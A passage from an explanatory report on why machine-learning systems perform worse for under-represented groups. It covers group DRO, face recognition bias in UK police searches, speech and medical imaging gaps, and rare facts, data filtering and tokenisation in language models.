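Pretraining appears to reduce the overall accuracy lost by training for the worst-off group. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that tuning for worst-group accuracy significantly lowers overall accuracy in models that start from random parameters, and that pretrained models partly avoid this. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) adapts CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, without using group labels in training. With the larger of two CLIP models, average accuracy was 1.8 points lower than with ordinary training. In the smaller one, the method trained 4,096 of more than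 25 million parameters.

Pretraining doesn't remove the problem. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, studied TabPFN, a pretrained model that classifies a new record by giving different amounts of attention to labelled ones. In a simulation, two large groups supplied 90% of the labelled records and two small groups 10%. Average accuracy over the four groups was about 66%, but accuracy on the worst group was about 31%. The model typically placed 97% of its attention on records from the same group when classifying a record from a large group, but only 23% when classifying one from a small group.

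Kim and colleagues then clustered the records to estimate the groups and applied group DRO to 0.016% of the model's parameters. Attention to the record's own group rose to 56% for the small groups and fell to 64% for the large ones. On five real data sets, the method had the highest average worst-group accuracy of those tested without true group labels.

Group DRO can also help when developers fine-tune a large language model. *STaR-DRO* (2026) found that it lowered the loss on Llama-3.3-70B compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The proof that weights lose their effect in large models may not apply here, because fine-tuning often ends before a model has fitted every example. A new variant, which limits the extra weight and gives it only to groups with unusually high loss, had an average group loss 34.4% lower than standard group DRO. It reduced the loss in nearly every group, so it did not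 simply move errors from one group to another.

These results support the older finding that training for the weakest group can work better than training on the average loss, but they don't establish which method is best. Most come from researchers testing their own methods, and the tasks and measures differ between studies. None of the studies tests the most capable current language models.

### Levelling down

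A developer can close the gap between two groups by making the model worse for the better-served one. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on group A and 60% accurate on group B. Replacing some of its correct answers for A with random ones until its accuracy on A also falls to 60% would remove the gap without helping anyone. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Derek Parfit used it as an objection to the view that equality is good in itself.

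The objection applies directly to any method that penalises only the difference between group errors. It applies less to group DRO, because harming A does nothing to reduce the largest group error. But group DRO doesn't always prevent unnecessary harm, because A's error can rise without changing the objective as long as it stays below B's. A developer can fix this by choosing, among models with the same largest group error, the one with the lowest average error. The tilted loss avoids the problem for any finite positive t, because it rises whenever one group's error rises and the others stay the same.

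In most of the measured results, the worst group gains accuracy while others lose some, so these are trade-offs rather than levelling down. But when Sagawa and colleagues set the constant C too high on Waterbirds, the small groups did better, the large ones did worse, and worst-group accuracy was lower than with a moderate value. On MultiNLI, resampling lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.2% and worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. The drop in worst-group accuracy is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the worst group benefited from the loss in average accuracy. The gap alone would not reveal such cases, so developers need to publish every group's accuracy before and after the change.

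A model's average can also fall without the model becoming worse at the task. The average accuracies on Waterbirds are calculated as if about 95% of birds appear on the matching background, where a model that relies on the background does well. With other proportions, average accuracy could fall as low as 63.7% for Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary model, but no lower than 91.4% for the group DRO model.

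### Collecting more data for the weak group

If the weak group's errors come from having too few examples, collecting more can help that group without harming the others. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original data, where 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird, and 91.9% on a version where half did. Group DRO and final-layer retraining reach about the same accuracy as the latter using the original data. For this task, better data therefore worked about as well as better training, though the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes birds.

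More data from the larger groups may add little. Idrissi and colleagues question the advice to "just collect more data", because subsampling did well on Waterbirds and CelebA with less than 5% of the images.

New examples can still affect other groups when the groups need different answers, because they change each group's share of the average loss. In the example where the model gives one number for two groups, doubling the cases from B raises B's share from 10% to 18%. The answer moves from 0.10 to 0.18, and A's error more than triples, from 0.01 to 0.033. The developer can prevent this by keeping each group's original weight in the loss, but then the extra cases don't help B in this example, because B's error didn't come from a lack of data.

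Where more data would help, the developer may not need equal numbers from every group. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for 117,649 mixtures of four groups. Equal shares gave an accuracy of 92.1%, averaged over the groups. About a tenth of the mixtures, some of them substantially unequal, reached at least 91.8%. The calculation assumes bell-shaped features that are equally informative about the label and the shortcut, and it ignores errors due to small samples. Pan and colleagues also use the slope of the accuracy formula to choose which groups to collect from next, and they report that on some data sets this improves accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal shares.

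## Errors on under-represented people in face recognition, speech and medicine

Researchers tested most of these remedies on photographs of birds and celebrities. The same kind of gap appears in software that identifies faces, transcribes speech and reads medical images, where an error can make an innocent person a suspect or delay a diagnosis. Researchers have measured these gaps both in finished products and in models they trained for a study. Product tests show the errors people face, but they rarely reveal the cause, because developers seldom publish their training data. Researchers can vary the data for their own models and see what changes, but those models may never be used in practice.

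*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known early test of commercial products. It evaluated three programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that predict a person's gender from a photograph. The test set was 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Across the three programs, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The programs classified gender and didn't identify people, so these error rates don't apply directly to face recognition.

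### Similarity scores and thresholds

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. In a false match, the system matches photographs of two different people. In a missed match, it fails to match two photographs of the same person. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy, according to *Face Recognition* (2026) by Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms from developers around the world. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones.

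A single threshold can give one group more false matches but fewer missed matches than another. Suppose scores for different people follow a bell curve centred at 0, scores for the same person follow one centred at 6, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 4, the system falsely matches about 1 pair in 32,000 and misses 2.3% of true matches. Now suppose another group's scores are all half a point higher. The same threshold falsely matches about 1 pair in 4,300, seven times as many, but misses only 0.6% of true matches. The second group's faces are no harder to tell apart, and a threshold of 4.5 would give that group the same error rates as the first. A NIST presentation shows this pattern in two groups under the same algorithm.

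Groups can also differ in how far apart the two curves are. If the curves overlap more in one group, no threshold will bring both of its error rates down to those of the other group.

### The UK police face search

British police can compare a photograph of an unknown person with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that the company Cognitec supplies for this search. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The test database held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

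When a volunteer's photograph was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, a search returns candidates even for people who aren't in the database. The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches for such people and counted a false match whenever a candidate scored above the threshold.

| Threshold | Missed, Asian | Missed, Black | Missed, White | False, Asian | False, Black | False, White |
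|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.1% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

The group with the most errors depends on the threshold and the type of error. At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches but missed Black volunteers most often. At 0.80, it missed few people in any group, but false matches were far more common for Black and Asian volunteers than for White ones. The laboratory found both differences statistically significant, but the size of the second is much less certain. The false-match rate for White volunteers was 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%, which suggests that it comes from a single person's photographs.

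The software missed fewer matches and made more false matches for Asian volunteers than for White volunteers at every threshold that produced false matches, as it would if all the Asian volunteers' scores were shifted upwards. At a threshold of 0.85, their error rates (0.8% missed and 0.2% false) were close to those of White volunteers at 0.80 (1.3% and 0.04%). Raising the threshold helped Black volunteers less. Both of their error rates at 0.85 were higher than those of White volunteers at 0.80, so the software also seems to be worse at telling their faces apart.

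The combined figures for Black volunteers hide how concentrated the false matches were among women. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. At 0.90, the software missed 17.0% of the men and 9.9% of the women, although this difference narrowly failed the laboratory's test of significance.

False matches mainly affect people in the database, who may become suspects, rather than the person in the photograph. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the photograph, so the effect on each group also depends on whose faces the police search for. The laboratory estimated each group's share of top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. White men made up 69% of those arrests but would be 29% of the false candidates. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and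 would be 27% of the false candidates, while Black women made up 1% and would be 9%.

Error rates in police work could be quite different from those in the test. The police database is about a hundred times larger, its groups are not the same size, and crime-scene images can be worse than the volunteers' mostly clear photographs. Officers also review the candidate matches, and the test did not measure how many false matches they catch.

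Wilding and Boffey report that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Raising the match threshold also produces fewer potential suspects. In the laboratory's test, raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false match but increased missed matches from 0.2% to 8.1%. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias.

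The Home Office says it has since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Error rates may still differ between groups. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec software had a false-match rate of 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White people, and the National Physical Laboratory considered the variation between groups too small to be statistically significant. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the test could easily miss a real difference of that size.

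### What causes the gaps in face recognition

Missed matches in face recognition depend strongly on image quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height can photograph very tall or short people at an awkward angle. False-match rates, however, differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similarity between faces, and gives under-representation in the training images as one possible reason for the difference between groups.

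The UK test fits this account. Volunteers in each group were photographed with the same types of camera, so equipment is unlikely to explain the large gap in false matches. Lighting may still have contributed to the missed matches. But the laboratory tested a finished product, so its results don't show what faces Cognitec trained it on.

Grother gives an example for men aged 20 to 35, using one algorithm at a threshold with an overall false-match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland, 1 in 1,600 for two born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana. For a man born in Poland and one born in Ghana, it was around 1 in a million. Some apparent false matches come from labelling errors, in which one person appears under two identities. But such errors could explain the fifteenfold gap between Poland and Ghana only if they were many times more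 common in some groups than in others.

In its 2019 report, NIST found that false-match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches often varied by factors below 3. False-match rates were highest for East Asian, West African and East African people. But a number of algorithms developed in China had low false-match rates on East Asian faces, according to a summary of the report by Explore AI Ethics (2019). This is good evidence that the difficulty doesn't lie entirely in the faces themselves, and it suggests that the mixture of training images matters, although the Chinese developers may have differed from others in more than their data. Women had more false matches than men across algorithms and data sets, which needs another explanation if the training sets contained plenty of women.

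NIST (2019) reported that in searches of a large database, the most equitable algorithms also ranked among the most accurate, so the gap doesn't seem necessary for higher accuracy.

In research models, a shortage of training examples may shift a group's similarity scores. Training a face recognition network raises the scores for pairs of photographs of the same person and lowers them for pairs of different people, but it has less effect on kinds of face that are rare in the training data. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) shows that the same score can then correspond to different probabilities of a true match for different kinds of face. Converting all scores to probabilities with a single increasing function doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of the pairs unchanged. Setting a separate threshold for each group can help, but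 it requires knowing the group of every person compared.

Brown and Russell instead estimate the probability of a match from both the score and where the two faces lie among all the faces the network has represented. This needs no group labels, but the results are mixed. They tested it on 24,000 pairs of faces from four ethnic groups, at a threshold allowing one false match in 1,000. One version raised the share of true matches accepted from 61.7% to 64.9% with one network but lowered it from 49.6% to 46.6% with another. They report that the method often improves the ranking of pairs in the worst-served group.

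### Speech recognition

*Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers in the United States. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. This rate is the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

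The gap was just as large on identical short phrases spoken by both groups. Differences in vocabulary and grammar can't explain that gap, so the problem probably lay in how the products processed the sound of the speech. A shortage of recordings of Black speakers in the training data is a plausible cause, but an outside test of this kind can't confirm it. The figures are for products from more than six years ago and don't show how large the gap is now.

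### Why a good predictor can perform unequally

Face and speech recognition tasks nearly always have a definite right answer. For example, two photographs either show the same person or they don't. The frequency of true matches in a group also doesn't affect its false-match rate, which is calculated only from pairs of different people. Medical predictions are different because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, which is the noise in the earlier decomposition. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that in such cases even the best possible predictor will usually perform unequally across groups whose data differ.

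Suppose patients with high-risk records have a 60% chance of a disease and patients with low-risk records have a 10% chance, regardless of group. A model estimates these probabilities exactly and flags everyone whose risk is above 50%. Half of the patients in group A have high-risk records, compared with a tenth in group B.

| Per 100 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk records | 50 | 10 |
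| Patients with the disease | 35 | 15 |
| Patients with the disease whom the model misses | 5 (14%) | 9 (60%) |
| Healthy patients whom the model flags | 20 (31%) | 4 (5%) |
| Accuracy | 75% | 87% |

The model misses 60% of the disease in B and 14% in A, even though it gives every patient the right probability. Because the probabilities are already right, more data from B would not change these rates. To find the nine cases it misses in B, the model would have to flag all the low-risk patients, 90% of whom are healthy. Its accuracy is higher for B, so which group it serves better depends on the measure used.

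Pfohl and colleagues show that how groups differ determines which comparison is informative. In the example, the groups have different mixtures of records, but a given record means the same thing in both, so comparing patients with the same record removes the gap. If instead a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, a model that doesn't use group membership will miss the same share of cases in each group.

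Neither comparison is enough if the same record implies a different risk in each group, or if the disease looks different between groups. A model that uses group membership should then predict better, as in the earlier example of two groups that need different answers. Even the best possible model for each group can be less accurate for one of them because that group has more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. Comparing people with the same predicted risk then removes the accuracy gap.

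Pfohl and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report a weighted comparison alongside the usual results for each group:

remaining difference = performance on the group − performance on everybody, weighted to resemble the group

The evaluator chooses which variable to match between the weighted population and the group, such as records, outcomes or predicted risks. In the example, giving more weight to low-risk records until they make up 90% of the total raises the share of missed disease in the whole population to 60%. This equals the share in B, so the mixture of records accounts for the entire gap. The evaluator should choose the variable using knowledge of how the data arose.

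They applied the method to US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in the recorded information explained much of the variation in performance across groups for predictions of whether a person earned more than $50,000, but generally not for predictions of whether a person had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the model improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, so the other columns lacked some relevant information.

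The remaining difference can be zero even when the model is poor. If some type of record is rare and occurs mostly in B, the model may have learned it badly from too few examples. It will then do equally badly on the few members of A who have such records, so weighting by records will make the gap disappear even though more data could have reduced the original gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a gap caused by this kind of poor fit from one that would remain with the best predictor. Retraining on samples of different sizes, as Chen and colleagues did with the income data, provides some evidence of which it is.

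The method also relies on representative data and correctly recorded outcomes. If doctors have overlooked a disease more often in one group, the data will list the overlooked patients as healthy. A model can reproduce those labels perfectly and still miss the same patients.

### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

These problems make gaps in medical imaging hard to interpret. For *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-served Patient Populations* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and co-workers trained research models on large public collections of chest X-rays. They measured under-diagnosis, the share of patients with a disease whom a model labels as healthy. The rate was higher for groups including women and Black patients, and higher still for some combinations of groups, such as Hispanic women.

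Large pretrained models can have the same problem. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) used chest X-rays from five data sets to test models pretrained on images and text. The models under-diagnosed disadvantaged groups more often than radiologists did, with especially high rates for Black women. Harder cases or poorer images would also affect radiologists, so the comparison makes them less likely to explain the whole gap.

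It is unclear how much of the gap comes from a shortage of training images. Women supply a large share of the images in the main collections, so scarcity alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the sexes. Labels may also contribute, because they usually come from software that reads radiologists' reports, and that software may make more mistakes for some groups. Differences in how common a disease is would not by themselves create a gap in under-diagnosis if sick patients' images looked the same in every group and healthy patients' images did too. But Gichoya and co-workers (2022) showed that models can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, so the images evidently do differ between groups.

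A model may be weakest on groups that hospitals don't record, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found with chest drains. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues trained a research model on 178,684 chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. They sorted test images into 15 clusters, using the model's predictions and a general description of each image from another network. Accuracy was below 60% in some clusters and around 90% in most. No group defined by one of the 20 recorded attributes, which included sex, age and other illnesses, had accuracy that low. The clusters didn't correspond closely to sex, age or ethnicity.

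In photographs of skin lesions, the same method found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which a model was only 5% accurate, so the model must have classed nearly all the benign lesions as malignant. But the clustering gives considerable weight to the model's own predictions, so it may partly have grouped the model's false alarms instead of finding a distinct type of lesion. To address this, Bissoto and colleagues checked whether lesions in a cluster look alike, and found that the clusters matched recorded features such as colour and size. The X-ray clusters did not match such features, so it is harder to say what the images in a weak cluster have in common or which images a developer should collect.

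### Marking English learners' answers

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of scarcity more directly in their study of automated marking, by adding examples from the rare group. For each of five questions, they trained a research model based on BERT to mark short science answers 0, 1 or 2, using only 1% of the available training answers. This 1% was about 1,400 answers per question, including between 5 and 26 top-scoring answers by English learners.

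Human markers gave the top mark to a smaller share of learners than of other pupils. The model widened this gap on all five questions by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, a relative increase of 3% to 9%. The gap can grow because the model marks good answers by learners too low or because it marks weak answers by other pupils too high, and the measure combines the two.

Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o, a large language model, to write new training examples. It rewrote the scientific content of a fluent speaker's top-scoring answer in the style of a learner's real answer. Another model discarded the results that didn't look like pupils' work. The table shows by how many percentage points the marking model widened the gap in top marks when trained with 20 of these answers or with 20 additional real ones.

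| Question | No extra answers | 20 synthetic answers | 20 real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

On average, the synthetic answers reduced the widening from 1.2 points to 0.7, and the real ones to 0.9. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Copying the learners' existing top-scoring answers, or asking GPT-4o to paraphrase them, helped less and noticeably widened the gap on question 4. A shortage of varied examples therefore seems to explain part of the problem. But the results varied considerably between training runs, so the small differences between real and synthetic answers are not reliable.

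Neither kind of extra answer helped on question 4, and 20 examples may have been too few. Wang and colleagues deliberately created an extreme shortage, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for a marking system trained on all the available answers. They also treat the human marks as correct. If the markers undervalued good science written in a learner's English, the model would learn to do the same, and adding more answers marked the same way wouldn't correct it.

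## Rare facts and small languages in language models

Researchers have studied scarcity in large language models on a much larger scale than in the marking experiment. They compared a model's accuracy on a fact with how often that fact appears in the training text.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched 2.1 terabytes of training text for the names of people, places and things. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The counts are approximate. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

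BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten training documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. The questions with few relevant documents don't seem to be inherently harder, because people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those with the fewest. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the model's answers came from those documents. Accuracy changed little on questions with few documents, because the model already did poorly on them.

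In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used an easier measure of how common a fact is, the monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. They concluded that making models larger mainly helps with popular facts.

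Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models were better at recalling rare facts, but that the improvement was slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of parameters doubled. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as in the largest BLOOM model. This projection accounts only for model size, but developers have since changed the training data and methods as well.

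### What frontier models store and what they recall

More recent models store most of these facts in their parameters but can't always recall them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the text that precedes the fact in the original article, typically about 100 words, and asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether the model could recall the fact by asking four questions without that text. Two were in the usual direction, such as which club a band first played at, and two were in reverse, such as which band first played at that club.

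The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without written reasoning before the answer. These models' storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but their recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning helped most with obscure facts and reverse questions.

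Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. If a model passed any single test 98% of the time for popular facts and 90% for obscure ones, and the results were independent, it would pass at least one of two tests almost always for popular facts and 99% of the time for obscure ones. It would pass all four questions 92% of the time for popular facts and 66% for obscure ones. An eight-point difference on single questions would therefore look like a one-point gap in storage and a 27-point gap in recall. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is probably smaller. The gains from reasoning also support the view that models store many facts they fail to recall, because reasoning adds no new information about the world.

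The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in the training data and may include more than once. A fact from an obscure Wikipedia page can still be much more common in the training data than one that appears only on a local website.

### Questions with two documented answers

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called ElephantBench from web pages that a widely used quality filter scores too low to keep. They used language models to find pairs of pages that give conflicting versions of the same fact. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two questions about each of 4,127 conflicts, one naming the subject and one describing it. An automated agent then looked for independent public sources for both answers, and human reviewers checked the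 results. This left 1,094 questions about 402 conflicts.

Pan and colleagues put the questions to 32 models that had no access to search, and told them to give every value they recalled if reputable sources differed. An answer with no wrong values counts as complete if it includes both documented values and as partial if it includes only one. All other answers count as failed. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers, and human graders agreed with 90% to 93% of its grades on a sample from four models.

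| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.38% | 45.25% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.37% | 47.44% | 2.19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.18% | 47.17% | 2.65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.15% | 50.46% | 5.39% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.27% | 59.23% | 8.50% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 28.24% | 57.22% | 14.53% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 12.25% | 46.25% | 41.50% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 1.65% | 17.00% | 81.35% |

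The strongest models nearly always gave at least one documented answer but gave both only about half the time. Kimi K3's two-point lead could be due to chance, since the questions cover only 402 disagreements. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models failed much less often, but mostly because they gave more partial answers. The largest Qwen model gave both answers to about a third of the questions it did not fail.

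Reasoning also helped unevenly. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points but slightly lowered the share for the two smallest Qwen models. The smallest Qwen model gave both 1817 and 1818 as Frederick Douglass's year of birth without reasoning, but with reasoning it gave only 1818 and described the records as consistent. On 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both answers.

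To relate these results to frequency, Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a public collection of web text supported each answer. They then fitted a regression for each outcome:

share of models with the outcome = α + β₁ × exposure of the more common answer + β₂ × exposure of the less common answer + error

Exposure is the logarithm of one plus the number of supporting documents, rescaled so that one unit equals one standard deviation. The table shows how much each outcome changes, in percentage points, when one answer's exposure rises by one unit and the other's stays the same.

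| One unit more exposure of | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common answer | −4.01 | +14.18 | −10.17 |
| The less common answer | +15.13 | −15.41 | +0.28 |

Models tend to fail less often when more documents give the common answer, and to answer more completely when more documents give the less common one. This would be expected if each version has to appear often enough in the training data for a model to recall it, but it does not prove it. The developers of most of these models have not published their training data, so the document counts are a proxy for what was in it. The regression also leaves out some of the ways in which facts differ.

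A partial answer isn't always worse than a complete one, because the less common account may be wrong. Mother Teresa was born on August 26 and baptised the next day, so a model that gives only August 26 as her birthday is right but gets partial credit. In another question, sources give both 78 and 80 as the number of members of New Zealand's parliament who supported a marriage bill at its first reading. Pan and colleagues classify the discrepancy as a corrected tally, so a model that gives only the corrected figure also gets partial credit. Requiring independent support for both answers doesn't remove this problem, because reputable sources can repeat an error.

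The results by type of disagreement support the same conclusion. Averaged over the models, 38.9% of answers were complete when the sources had measured or estimated something differently, as with the death toll of the 1918 flu, compared with 18.0% when the sources directly contradicted each other. Some of the accounts missing from the second group are probably errors that a careful writer would leave out. ElephantBench therefore gives good evidence that models omit less common accounts, but it overstates how often that is a fault.

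### What quality filters remove

Developers usually build training sets by filtering web archives such as Common Crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measures how much of a random sample of Common Crawl passes some widely used filters.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Little repeated text within a page | 45.3% |
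| A classifier's score for being in English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these with similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and low-quality pages | 2.1% |

Pages in languages other than English are lost first to the English filter, which discards a page in Zulu however well written it is. For rare facts in English, the effect of filtering depends on whether the fact also appears on a page that the filter keeps. Pan and colleagues used the DCLM-Baseline classifier to select low-scoring pages, and the best models still gave at least one answer to nearly every question based on those pages. But the researchers kept only questions whose answers also appeared in independent sources such as Wikipedia. They would therefore have excluded any fact found only on discarded pages, the kind that filtering is most likely to remove.

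Filtering can also affect subjects unevenly. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that a filter based on a model's judgement of quality removed another 24.8% of documents after simpler rules had been applied. It removed a far larger share than average of pages on games, online communities and reference material, but only a small share of those on religion and clothing. A rare subject can therefore survive filtering almost intact.

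Filtering helps when computing power is limited. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to removing bad data, and warns that small, high-quality collections are less useful for training because they lack diversity. Mohri and colleagues tested whether the benefit lasts as models grow. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered versions no matter how long it trained.

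Mohri and colleagues found that the larger models benefited even from extra pages with their words shuffled at random. They suggest that a shuffled page about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris" together, which is the kind of co-occurrence Kandpal and colleagues counted. It is therefore plausible that discarded pages help with rare facts, but the experiment doesn't test this because it measures average loss over English text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of their archive without a filter may become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is far beyond current practice, so developers with less computing power still have reason to filter.

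### How tokenisers split small languages

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Developers usually build the tokeniser by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. This is another case of optimising for the average, because it shortens the sample as a whole. Common English words become single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in the sample stay in pieces. In the standard encoding, each letter of the Amharic script takes three bytes, so in the worst case a tokeniser that starts from bytes splits every letter into three tokens.

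A model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer sequence. If it predicts each token of a name correctly 98% of the time, it gets a ten-token name right only 82% of the time. A text split into more tokens also takes more computation to process, and less of it fits within a limit on input length.

Splitting words into tokens also distorts measurements of how much text a language has. Mohri and colleagues' figure of 28.2% for English is a share of tokens. If the remaining text used twice as many tokens per word as English, English would make up about 44% of the words.

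Badhe and colleagues cite research showing severe drops in performance on Amharic and on Sepedi, a language of South Africa. They attribute the drops to a shortage of text and to complex word forms that standard tokenisers fail to capture. These two causes usually occur together, so such results can't show how much each contributes. Comparing the same language in two scripts is more informative. Many people in India type their languages in Latin letters, and Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which models handled these messages consistently worse than messages in the languages' own scripts. The models often seemed to identify what the writer wanted, but the unfamiliar spelling still caused problems.

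The weakness affects more than factual accuracy. Badhe and colleagues describe research in which models were more likely to produce harmful content and less likely to follow instructions in languages with little training data. In another study, models often failed reasoning tasks in African American English that they reliably solved in standard English. Missing facts can't explain those failures, because the tasks differed only in dialect.

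A fact may be common in one language and rare in another, so a model's accuracy in a small language also depends on how well it transfers facts between languages. The 2022 document counts by Kandpal and colleagues don't measure this transfer. BLOOM was trained on many languages, but they counted only English documents and tested only English questions.

### Cutting off improbable words

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one. Many programs ignore the least likely tokens to prevent nonsense. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

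Suppose a model is completing a sentence about where a little-known painter was born. It gives Paris a probability of 50%, Lyon 25%, Marseille 17%, and the small town where she was actually born 5%. Under top-p sampling with p set to 0.9, the program keeps only the three cities, which add up to 92%, so it can never produce the right answer. Badhe and colleagues list this as one way language models lose rare knowledge.

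For a single answer, however, the loss is small, because this model would have been wrong 95% of the time without the cut-off. An experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests that the effect on facts is slight in practice too. They ran GPT-OSS-120B on ElephantBench once with no top-p cut-off and once always picking the most likely token, the most severe cut-off possible. Complete answers went from 22.67% to 22.49%, and failures fell from 24.41% to 23.03%. In three other models, the same switch also changed complete answers by less than half a point.

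Cut-offs may matter more when people use a model to write many texts. A word or name that should appear in 5% of the texts could be missing from all of them. An accuracy test on single questions would not detect this.

### Rare diseases

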